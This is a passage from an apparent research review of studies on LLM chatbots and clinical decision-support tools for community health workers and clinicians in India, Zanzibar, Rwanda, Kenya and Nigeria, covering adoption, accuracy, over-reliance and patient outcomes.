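Each nurse received an average of 461 requests, more than four a day, and ignored most of them. Few requests led to a consensus answer, and those answers took 59 hours on average. By then, ASHAs had usually found the answer elsewhere.

The nurses were not paid for the work, and many saw it as one more online task. Some feared that a wrong answer, or an admission that they did not know, would go on record. They also could not ask the ASHA for more details. One nurse did not answer a question about how much walking is safe in pregnancy, because it depends on the pregnancy and she knew nothing about this one.

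Speech recognition made some questions harder to understand. It transcribed the BCG vaccine as "BCC", and a nurse ignored the question because she thought it concerned a vaccine she had never heard of. Recordings were attached to the questions, but nurses often didn't want to play them in public. In another case, the software transcribed a newborn's slow breathing as a "slow mother-in-law" because the Hindi words sound similar. GPT-4 still correctly answered the question the ASHA had meant to ask.

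The consensus rule also caused delay. Nurses sent an average of 2.3 replies per question, fewer than the three required. Accepting a single reply would have been faster, but a single nurse could be wrong. One ASHA said that a nurse had given a deworming drug to a woman three months pregnant, when the usual time is the sixth month. A paid rota of nurses, with a doctor to check difficult answers, might solve both problems, but somebody would have to keep paying for it after the pilot.

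The speech errors are typical of this kind of tool, but the unpaid work is an old problem. The doctors in the ImTeCHO trial also made little use of their part of the system. Adding an expert to an AI tool makes it safer only if the expert has the time and a reason to reply.

### Trust and over-reliance

Before the trial, a field worker trained each small group of ASHAs for about 15 minutes, warning them that the chatbot's answers might be wrong and that they should check with a nurse if unsure. At first many did check, by asking questions they already knew the answers to or comparing the chatbot's replies with a handbook or a nurse's advice. The replies seemed right, so these ASHAs gradually stopped checking.

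ASHAs said they would be more inclined to believe the chatbot than their nurse if the two disagreed. The chatbot's welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner, and one ASHA reasoned that "whatever the government says is correct". Its "I don't know" replies also increased the ASHAs' confidence, because they took these replies as a sign that the chatbot would answer only when it had the right information.

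This trust was understandable, since an ASHA who gets a correct answer nearly every time has little reason to keep checking. In the pilot, test users reviewed 374 responses, of which 75 were "I don't know". Of the other 299, 9 (3%) were inaccurate, three of them because government documents contradicted one another. Two doctors who reviewed separate sets of answers gave average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%.

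An ASHA may not notice when the chatbot's answers are inaccurate. Of the 18 ASHAs interviewed, only one reported answers that conflicted with what she knew. She had found two, and Ramjee and colleagues say the chatbot was right both times. If 3% of its 1,348 automatic answers were inaccurate, as in the pilot, about 40 were wrong, and the interviewees seem to have noticed none of them. The actual number may have been lower, because the researchers had corrected faults after the pilot, or higher, as the second doctor's score suggests. Some errors may also have been trivial.

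On a crowded day, an ASHA swapped two babies' vaccines, giving a younger baby the one meant for a baby of three and a half months, and the older baby the younger one's. She asked the chatbot, which replied that she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She was relieved, and said she would otherwise have kept visiting the homes to make sure the babies were well. The advice may have been sound, but the chatbot had not examined the babies, and a supervisor would have wanted to know about the mix-up.

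Workers may also have relied too heavily on the older tools. Neither Cochrane review of those tools found a study that had looked for unintended consequences, so workers may have followed faulty rules without anyone recording it. But an LLM can give advice on almost any subject, including ones its developers never tested, which leaves more room for errors that a worker can't recognise.

The study probably shows the chatbot at its best. The researchers interviewed only ASHAs who had asked at least 10 questions and nurses who had answered at least two. A field worker phoned all the participants regularly, and Khushi Baby was already paying for their mobile data through another project. The developers also ran the evaluation.

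### Two years later

Sehgal and colleagues reported less favourable findings on use in a study published in September 2026. They interviewed 20 ASHAs in 12 villages in southern Rajasthan, mainly about family-planning advice, and also asked about ASHA Saheli, ASHABot's name on WhatsApp. Nineteen had heard of it, but none had used it in the past month, and several seemed to confuse it with other digital tools.

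A result of zero among only 20 people is compatible with up to about 15% of ASHAs in the area using the chatbot each month. These ASHAs may not be the ones in the 2024 trial, and the study had no logs. But several appeared to think the researchers were assessing them for the government, which would give them a reason to exaggerate their use rather than hide it. The low figure is therefore fairly believable, at least for these villages.

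One ASHA, when asked when she had last used the chatbot, described how much digital reporting she now had to do on top of her work in the village. Another said ASHAs could not afford to use WhatsApp to pass on information. At the end of the interviews, several brought up workload, reporting and late incentive payments. Ethiopia's health extension workers had a similar gap between their favourable view of their app and their use of it, although half used it regularly.

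The ASHAs needed help with some medical facts. Before each interview, an actor telephoned the ASHA and posed as a woman seeking family-planning advice. One ASHA recommended a weekly contraceptive pill but could not remember the details. The ASHAs' estimates of recovery time after sterilisation ranged from 8–10 days to two months. A chatbot with the right guideline could probably correct both problems if the ASHA had time to consult it.

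A chatbot would be less useful for much of the rest of the conversation. Callers worried about who would support them in old age without a son, or who would do the housework after an operation. ASHAs often responded with more information about health risks. One said in her interview, "We are tired of explaining", about families who repeatedly declined sterilisation. More explanation from a chatbot might add to the pressure on a woman who has already understood and decided against sterilisation.

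Some ASHAs wanted to use AI in that way. Sehgal and colleagues showed them a different chatbot, which played a reluctant woman so that they could practise. Two ASHAs proposed playing its recordings to families who would not agree. In the 2024 trial, an ASHA showed two hesitant women ASHABot's reply about a contraceptive injection, and both came for the injection the next morning. The reply corrected a false belief that the injection causes permanent infertility, so it may well have helped them choose. But their agreement alone does not prove that, and an ASHA who treats the chatbot as an authority may use it to end a discussion that the woman wants to continue.

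### An offline assistant for midwives in Zanzibar

Slow connections and expensive data are less of a problem if the AI runs on the worker's own device. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes such an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant stores 87 guideline documents on an Android device. When a nurse asks a question, it finds the three most relevant passages, and a small LLM writes an answer that cites them. After installation, it needs no internet connection, and the question never leaves the device.

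Older apps could work offline without giving worse advice because their if-then rules take up little space. An LLM small enough for a phone or tablet is considerably weaker than one on a server. Ren compared two small models on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya. The more helpful model gave 4, 11 and 15 dangerous answers under three sets of instructions. The other gave no more than one under any set, but with its original instructions it often just told the nurse to see a doctor. The developers chose the safer model and rewrote its instructions, which cut these unhelpful replies from about 33% to 3%.

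The wording of a question can still change the answer a lot. When Ren asked about a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the assistant named suitable drugs and tests. When Ren described the same patient as having "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy, the assistant found less useful passages and recommended only "an antiemetic", without naming one. The correct guidance was on the device both times, but a nurse would have no way of knowing that the plainer phrase worked better.

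It would help if the assistant could detect when it had found the wrong passages and tell the user, as ASHABot's "I don't know" replies were meant to do. Ren tested several signals for detecting this, but none was reliable enough. The guidelines also contradict one another in at least 16 places. For example, active labour begins when the cervix is 4 centimetres open in one World Health Organization document and 5 centimetres in another.

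Ren calls the assistant a research prototype and lists four main things it needs before nurses use it with patients.

| Still missing | What the developers have so far |
|---|---|
| A study with nurse-midwives | Test questions only; late funding prevented a planned field study |
| Review by clinicians | Safety and quality scores from other LLMs, one of which they had compared with doctors' ratings on a separate set of answers |
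| Swahili | English only; they withdrew an earlier bilingual version because they had not tested it |
| Tests on cheap devices | A typical answer took 43 seconds on a high-end tablet |

The developers wanted an answer in under a minute, but Ren estimates that the cheaper devices likely in Zanzibar would take about twice as long as the tablet, or nearly 90 seconds. The current instructions may take even longer, because the timings came from earlier ones that produced shorter answers. The model also needs a device with at least 6 gigabytes of memory. A smaller model would need only 4 and took about 21 seconds on the same tablet, but the developers have not tested either model on cheap hardware. They also have not measured how quickly repeated use drains the battery, which matters in a clinic with unreliable electricity.

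These are old problems, and the developers deserve credit for describing them before the assistant reaches a clinic. Some of the work could start before a full field study. Clinicians could review the existing answers, and a few nurses could try the assistant on their own phones with invented patients. The developers would then learn, without putting any patients at risk, whether the nurses gave up waiting for an answer or could not ask their question in English.

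## Do large language models improve the care that frontline workers give?

In written tests, large language models (LLMs) have answered health workers' questions better than local doctors and nurses. In clinics, they have led staff to write better notes and change many of their decisions, but nobody has yet shown that more patients recover as a result. The best evidence comes from three studies of staff with three-year diplomas, two in one Kenyan clinic network and one in Nigeria. Community health workers, who have far less training, have so far taken part mainly in tests on written questions and small field studies.

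### Written questions from Rwanda

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected questions from 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda. After a day's training, the workers spent three weeks recording questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Each recording described a patient, what the worker had done, and what she wanted to know. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings for problems such as inaudible speech or missing essential details. Of the remaining 5,609, 1,133 were about malaria and 802 were about the health of mothers and newborns.

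Local general practitioners, senior nurses and five LLMs answered the questions. Experienced Rwandan doctors scored the answers to 506 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. In English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 4.53. The lowest-scoring model, Meditron-70B, averaged 3.99, better than the general practitioners' average of about 3.7.

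The clinicians lost many points for leaving things out. General practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important. Their answers were shorter, and the raters seemed to prefer the LLMs' fuller, more structured ones. Some of the missing information may have mattered to the patient, but a worker treating a sick child might prefer a short answer.

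Meditron's answers in Kinyarwanda were unusable. The other four models scored slightly lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, by an average of 0.15 points, but still outscored the clinicians. An answer in Kinyarwanda cost 0.44 US cents, compared with 0.35 in English, because the models split Kinyarwanda text into more tokens. The project paid general practitioners $5.43 and nurses $3.80 per answer.

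These prices do not include checking the LLMs' answers, which could cost far more than producing them. The project paid its raters $9.17 per assessment. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that checking the answer to one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that price.

The scores probably overstate how well the models would do in a village. Nurses had removed about a fifth of the recordings, and linguists had corrected the transcripts of the rest. A live tool would have to rely on the phone software's uncorrected transcripts, and in the ASHABot trial that software transcribed a baby's slow breathing as a "slow mother-in-law". The worker would also have to notice the important symptoms, describe them, and act on the answer.

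### Kenya: green, yellow and red alerts

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers provide most of the care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that Penda built into its electronic records using GPT-4o. Clinicians had to click a button to consult an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the new version check every visit automatically.

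When a clinician finishes one part of the record and moves to the next, the software sends the LLM what she has written so far, along with instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines and describe what Penda's clinics can offer. The LLM returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which she can open or ignore |
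| Red | A serious risk to safety | A pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing |

A clinician who acknowledges a red alert can still leave her plan unchanged. If she changes it, the software checks the record again.

Penda had to experiment to find the right moment for an alert. It first considered running the check when the clinician sent a patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then she had often explained her plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. Penda also decided that missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, should trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history had to be more serious to trigger one, because early versions produced too many alerts about them.

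From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their article total 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

### What "active deployment" changed

In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult had training but little further encouragement. At the start, about 35–40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The share was similar for comparison clinicians, who did not see the alerts because the software ran the same checks on their records but hid the results.

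One infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in this period. The tool had produced red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. At the time, the alerts did not appear reliably.

In March, Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Clinicians who used the tool well coached their colleagues, and clinical leaders presented real cases in which an alert had improved care. Managers tracked how many of each clinician's visits ended with a red alert, told her how she compared with her peers, and offered help if she was ignoring alerts. Penda also praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient collected the medicine, so coaches asked them to type during the visit.

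The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The reduction in errors also grew in every category except the choice of tests. The table gives relative reductions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | First month | During active deployment |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
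| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The results imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. This would be a considerable improvement, but nearly half of all visits would still include a treatment error.

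Active deployment probably contributed to the larger effect, but the study can't separate its contribution from that of other changes. During the first month, Penda revised the LLM's instructions and fixed a fault that had made the advice arrive too late. Clinicians also had more practice with the tool by March.

A more serious problem is that the raters could judge only what clinicians had written down. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asks about vomiting and records the answer will get a better rating than one who asks and records nothing, even if both give the patient the same treatment.

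Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that suited the tool. GPT-4.1, another LLM, rated the records and found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while the doctors who rated them found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest the change in note-writing as one possible reason for this gap. It can't easily explain the whole improvement, since the doctors found one too. The doctors often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, but random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

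The colours were informative. Doctors found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. But by these ratings, a clinician who took green to mean her treatment was correct would have been wrong about a third of the time.

The effect on patients was unclear. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39% of them. Of these, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' behaviour also did not reliably reflect the quality of their care. Patients whose medicines the raters thought inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had been hoping for those medicines.

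The tool also lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes to 16.4. For a clinician who sees 30 patients a day, that would add more than an hour and a half of work. The doctors in rural Beijing who saw 75 patients a day could not have used a tool that slowed them this much.

OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped analyse the results. Most of the other researchers worked for Penda. These ties are a reason to give more weight to the trial that followed, which had an independent panel and outcomes chosen in advance.

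### The Kenyan randomised trial

The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026).

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and two family doctors independently judged each possible failure. Neither the callers nor the doctors knew which clinicians had the tool.

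Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

This can happen when the two groups' patients are distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. The researchers had assigned clinicians rather than patients to the two groups, and some clinicians saw many more people than others. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw total will make the tool look worse than it is.

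An invented example with two clinics shows how the direction can reverse.

| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| A, sicker patients | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| B, healthier patients | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 20 of 1,500 (1.3%) |
| Total | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the total is higher with it because most of its patients attended clinic A, where failures are more common. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed each clinic and clinician to have a different underlying failure rate, so their adjusted result depended more on comparisons between similar patients. It is therefore the better estimate. It changed little, to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03), when they also adjusted for factors such as the patient's age and diagnosis and the clinician's experience.

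Even so, the adjusted result does not show that the tool worked. It corresponds to about 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial had enough patients to reliably detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, or 10 fewer per 1,000, but the estimated effect was only about half that size.

The imprecision was probably mainly due to Agweyu and colleagues hoping for too large an effect. They attribute it partly to a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the rate in the comparison group was 2%, as they had planned.

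The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital, and the independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. With so few events, the result is compatible with anything from a 70% cut in the odds of death or admission to nearly double the odds (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 0.30 to 1.94).

### Better notes, cheaper antibiotics and ignored alerts

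The tool improved the records. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to clinicians with AI Consult for their diagnoses (odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36), treatment plans (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) and completeness (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27). However, clinicians could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record, so some of the better notes may contain the LLM's reasoning rather than theirs.

The tool did not clearly change how clinicians managed several common conditions. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. The diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly differ either.

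Spending on antibiotics fell slightly, by an adjusted $0.15 per patient ($0.04 to $0.25), from an average of $3.85. The LLM cost $0.04 per patient, less than the saving. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the records system, training and support.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the LLM's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases.

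Even if every refusal was unjustified, 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed the advice at least partly. The panel presumably thought that many of them should have done more. But it was judging from records, and a clinician may have had a good reason that she did not write down, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the tool missed a dangerous mistake and displayed a green tick.

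### Nigeria: a doctor sees the same patient

Abaluck and colleagues studied LLM feedback at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, where 21 community health extension workers saw 660 patients between January and May 2025. Each worker wrote a care plan, received the LLM's comments and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently, so the evaluation didn't rely on notes alone. Later, the doctor compared the worker's two plans without being told which was which.

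The study measured whether the LLM's advice brought the worker's plan closer to what a doctor who had met the patient thought was right. The LLM never affected anyone's treatment, so the results can't show whether its advice would help patients recover faster.

Workers often acted on the advice, changing the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. They said the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and reported an error in only 0.5%.

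The doctors saw less improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and this share fell by only 0.9 percentage points after revision, with a confidence interval from a 4.0-point fall to a 2.2-point rise. This comparison covers 450 patients and leaves out the early weeks, when a software fault revealed the order of the plans. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but workers also ordered more tests that the doctors considered useless.

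Three academic doctors reviewed the records of 59 patients they had not met. By their count, the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The doctors at the clinic found a drop of only 4 points for the same patients, which could have been due to chance.

Much of the disagreement seems to have been about high blood pressure. The LLM prompted workers to do more about it, and the academic doctors thought this more valuable than the clinic doctors did. The academic doctors may have better understood the long-term risks because they had more training, while the clinic doctors had met the patients and may have doubted that they would take the treatment. The study doesn't show who was right. The researchers had picked these 59 cases because the clinic doctors had rated them as especially harmful or much changed by the LLM.

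For an objective check, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the worker had ordered them.

| Condition | Change after the LLM's advice | Positive tests among those changed |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 31 tests removed | 1 |
| Anaemia | 27 tests added | 1 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 tests added | 1 |

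Removing malaria tests was mostly sensible, since the study took place in the dry season and few patients had the disease. The added tests were cheap but found almost nobody who needed treatment. Overall, the advice made no clear difference to whether patients with these conditions would have received the right drug.

The worker's mistake caused the one positive malaria test to disappear. The LLM had advised her to make sure the test was positive before giving the drug, but she deleted the test and kept the drug.

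### Could the workers tell good advice from bad?

Developers often rely on the health worker to reject bad advice. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues classified each of the LLM's recommendations by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's. The LLM made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had an unclear effect.

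Workers followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the doctor's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. They therefore passed over most of the advice, but were barely more likely to follow good recommendations than bad ones. This comparison relies on another LLM, GPT-5, to classify the recommendations, and assumes that the doctor's plan was the better one.

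The LLM's advice was poor partly because it relied on what the workers had recorded. When the researchers gave the LLM the doctor's description of the patient instead, its recommendations about tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's. Better history-taking would therefore solve only part of the problem.

The result casts some doubt on the first Kenyan study, which also depended on doctors reading records, but does not overturn it, because the conditions differed. Penda had spent months adjusting its tool and coaching clinicians who were treating real patients. The Nigerian workers knew that a doctor would take over, and they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor anyway.

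### Why the effect on patients may have been small

Most primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does. If only 20 in 1,000 have a treatment failure, even a perfect tool can prevent at most 20, and some of those failures will have causes outside the consultation, such as a patient who can't afford the medicine. Other benefits, such as fewer strokes from better control of blood pressure, would take much longer than 14 days to appear.

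Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that Penda's care was already good, leaving less room for improvement. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and adherence to certain guidelines rose to over 90% after it introduced a rule-based tool in 2019–2020, alongside other improvements. But the raters in the first study found treatment errors in more than half of visits without AI Consult, so by their standard there seems to have been plenty of room for improvement.

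Public and rural clinics may have more to gain than Penda's, but they may find it harder to benefit. Penda had its own laboratories, pharmacies and electronic records, and staff who could fix the software. A rural clinic with few drugs and a weak connection would get less from the same advice.

Some comparison clinicians in the trial may have already learned from the tool. During the first study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it, which suggests that they were making fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The trial started four days after that study, in the same network. If it assigned clinicians afresh, about half of its comparison group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. Clinicians could also share what they had learned with colleagues at the same clinic. Either effect would make the tool look less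 effective than it was.

The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the first study found its largest effects while Penda was coaching and ranking clinicians. The trial is therefore a better guide to what happens when a clinic introduces such a tool without added incentives.

Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which Penda had chosen partly because it answered quickly. AI companies have since released much stronger models. Research on health workers often lags well behind such releases. For example, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), a Nigerian study of ChatGPT-3.5, came out in November 2026.

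A stronger model might have helped more in Nigeria, where much of the advice moved plans away from the doctor's. It would probably have made less difference to Penda's red alerts, because the panel already considered 92% of that advice safe and appropriate, and the larger problem was how clinicians responded to it.

### Trials under way in Rwanda and Nigeria

Two further studies involve workers closer to the village, but neither appears to have published results by early December 2026.

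In Rwanda, community health workers use a phone app that takes them through a fixed series of questions. According to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025), the fixed questions limit what workers can record, so they refer some patients too late and others unnecessarily. In the study, the app records the whole conversation with the patient, software transcribes it, and an LLM suggests a diagnosis, a treatment plan and whether to refer them.

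*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for the study in the districts of Nyabihu and Musanze. An expert panel judges the LLM's suggestions, and the workers do not see them, so a bad one can't harm a patient. The study is a harder test than the Rwandan question set because the LLM has to work from a real conversation instead of a corrected summary. But it can't show whether workers would follow the advice. PATH expected results in September 2025 and hoped to start a full trial by the end of that year.

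The Nigerian study tests a free telephone hotline that extension workers can call from a basic phone without an internet connection. A worker asks her question aloud and hears an answer from a large language model. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) reports that 100 workers in Kano and Oyo states would use the hotline for about 3,000 patients, starting in June 2025.

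Medical experts check the transcripts on the same day. If an answer is unsafe, an expert phones the worker with a correction, and the team tries to reach the patient. This protects patients during the study, but it also means the results will be for a hotline backed by doctors. If a ministry later ran the hotline without them, it would be offering a service that the study had not tested.

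## Does the older record predict how AI tools fail?

The failures of earlier tools are a fairly good guide to why frontline health workers leave AI tools unused or can't act on the advice. They are a poor guide to what happens when a worker trusts wrong advice, because people can usually trace an error in the fixed rules in older tools, and few researchers checked whether those tools misled anyone.

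### The argument from precedent

Mathur and colleagues made an early version of the argument in 2020, before large language models (LLMs) reached clinics. They observed that people who introduce a new technology often start afresh, from the top down and in isolation, and end up with something that few people use. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Many earlier digital tools for frontline workers fell out of use or made no measurable difference.
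2. The main causes lay outside the software. The tools did not fit the work, workers had little reason to use them, nobody secured the money to keep them going, or workers could not act on the advice.
3. AI tools are going to the same workers, and the same causes still operate.
4. Therefore, AI tools will probably fail in the same ways unless somebody removes those causes.

Mathur and colleagues did not go this far. They thought AI could help, and wanted its developers to copy what had worked for OpenMRS and DHIS2. But they described causes of failure that could easily persist. At one institution in western Kenya, staff kept duplicate paper and electronic records for years because backups could fail and the electricity could be off for weeks. The records were still incomplete. A woman with HIV who became pregnant moved from the HIV clinic to the antenatal clinic and back again, her baby went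 to a third clinic, and the separate systems could not track them both. An AI tool that relied on those records would lack the same information.

The argument can't provide a probability of failure, because nobody has calculated a failure rate for community health workers' tools. Its conclusion also depends on the causes being similar, not just the settings. For example, an ASHA may have a reporting app and a chatbot on the same phone. She may give up on the app if she has to enter everything twice. The chatbot doesn't require her to enter records, so double entry can't be a direct reason for ignoring it, although the hours she spends on the app might be. Conversely, slow uploads held up work in both a Thai eye clinic and an Ethiopian health post, although the two settings have little in common.

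Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, offer a way to decide whether two causes are alike. They identified eleven kinds of mismatch between an AI tool and the work around it, drawing on fieldwork in an English falls-prevention programme, 22 long-running studies and workshops with 15 practitioners. These mismatches can arise in three ways: managers far from the patient fix the tool's purpose early, the technology is too rigid for the work, or workers adapt the tool in ways its designers did not expect.

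A better model doesn't help if a manager chose the wrong purpose for the tool, so precedents of that kind should apply to AI. It may well make the tool less rigid, so precedents about fixed forms are less relevant. The framework is also limited because none of its eleven mismatches describes a worker who relies too much on a wrong answer. Most of them make workers use a tool less or make its output less accurate.

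### Sorting the evidence by cause

The table sorts the AI studies by the four causes in the argument.

| Old cause | Found again with AI | Expected but not found | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the work | Slow uploads in Thailand; a ten-minute questionnaire in rural Beijing; clinicians in Kenya who did not ask for advice | Longer visits in the Kenyan trial | LLMs used alongside compulsory paper registers |
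| Weak or harmful incentives | Unpaid nurses in Rajasthan who ignored most of the ASHAs' questions | Resistance to ranking in Kenya, over seven weeks | Pay that depends on following AI advice |
| No lasting owner or money | Possibly the ASHA chatbot, which none of 20 ASHAs had used in the past month | Early abandonment of Google's eye-screening model | A handover from a donor to a ministry |
| No power to act on advice | Scans and drugs that clinics did not have | A clear benefit to patients in Kenya, where clinicians could test and prescribe | LLM advice for community workers who can only refer |

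The best evidence on fit comes from the first, on-request version of AI Consult at Penda Health, because the software logged every use. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024, averaging 22%. Clinicians who felt confident about a case often did not consult the tool. Others lost their internet connection, or received advice that named a drug unavailable in Kenya or a test their clinic rarely did.

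Penda then solved several of these familiar problems. It made the tool run automatically. Replies slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, so engineers rewrote the software to answer in under three seconds on average, according to Korom and colleagues. They also found that clinicians had been waiting in case a warning appeared, so they added a green tick to show when there was none. The first study of this version had found that visits took over three minutes longer with the tool, but in the later randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues found a median visit length of 11 minutes in both groups. The older record therefore predicted Penda's early difficulties but not how they ended. Penda could make these changes quickly because it worked closely with its software supplier and could watch its own clinicians at work. A health ministry with thousands of remote posts would probably take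 longer.

The evidence on incentives is thinner. ASHABot's nurses received no pay for answering and mostly didn't answer, as the older record would suggest. At Penda, managers coached clinicians and ranked them by the share of their visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and that share roughly halved. The study reported no resistance to the ranking, but it covered only seven weeks. In Udaipur, the monitored nurses came to work more often for about six months before their attendance fell. A clinician may also be able to improve her ranking without changing the patient's care, by adding a sentence to her notes that clears the alert.

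Abaluck and colleagues point out that the workers in the Nigerian study were not really treating anyone, so they had no patients pressing them for a particular drug and no reason to increase the clinic's revenue. In normal work, either of these incentives could lead a worker to reject sound advice against prescribing.

The effects of ownership and money remain almost untested, because most of the studies were short and had outside funding. Mathur and colleagues expected high costs to exclude poorer health systems, citing an estimate of nearly $220,000 to validate and integrate one kidney disease application at a single American hospital system. The LLM in AI Consult cost $0.04 per patient, so that barrier is now much lower. Their warning that messaging platforms such as WhatsApp may have incentives that don't match those of a health programme still applies, because ASHABot depends on WhatsApp.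 Google's eye-screening model has outlasted its difficult field study by several years. But none of these AI tools has yet faced a ministry deciding that it wanted a different system, which is what ended India's Common Application Software.

Community health workers' ability to act on advice depends heavily on supplies. *Stock-outs of essential medicines among community health workers* (Olaniran, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) combined 28 articles covering 62,372 community workers and 2,383 health centres. About 29% of the workers had run out of an essential medicine, compared with 9% of the health centres. Distribution was the most commonly reported problem. Some health centres met their own needs first, or topped up their stocks with medicines meant for community workers. Supplies were also often disrupted when an agreement with a donor ended, so short-term funding can leave workers unable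 to act on advice.

The trials of rule-based tools suggested that advice helps most when the worker can prescribe and has the drugs. Penda's clinicians had both, but the trial still found no clear reduction in treatment failure or in antibiotic prescribing for fever. Rwanda's rule-based ePOCT+, helped by extra tests, cut antibiotic prescribing sharply. The ability to prescribe and a supply of drugs may be necessary for a tool to help, but the Penda trial suggests they are not always enough.

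### What the older record did not predict

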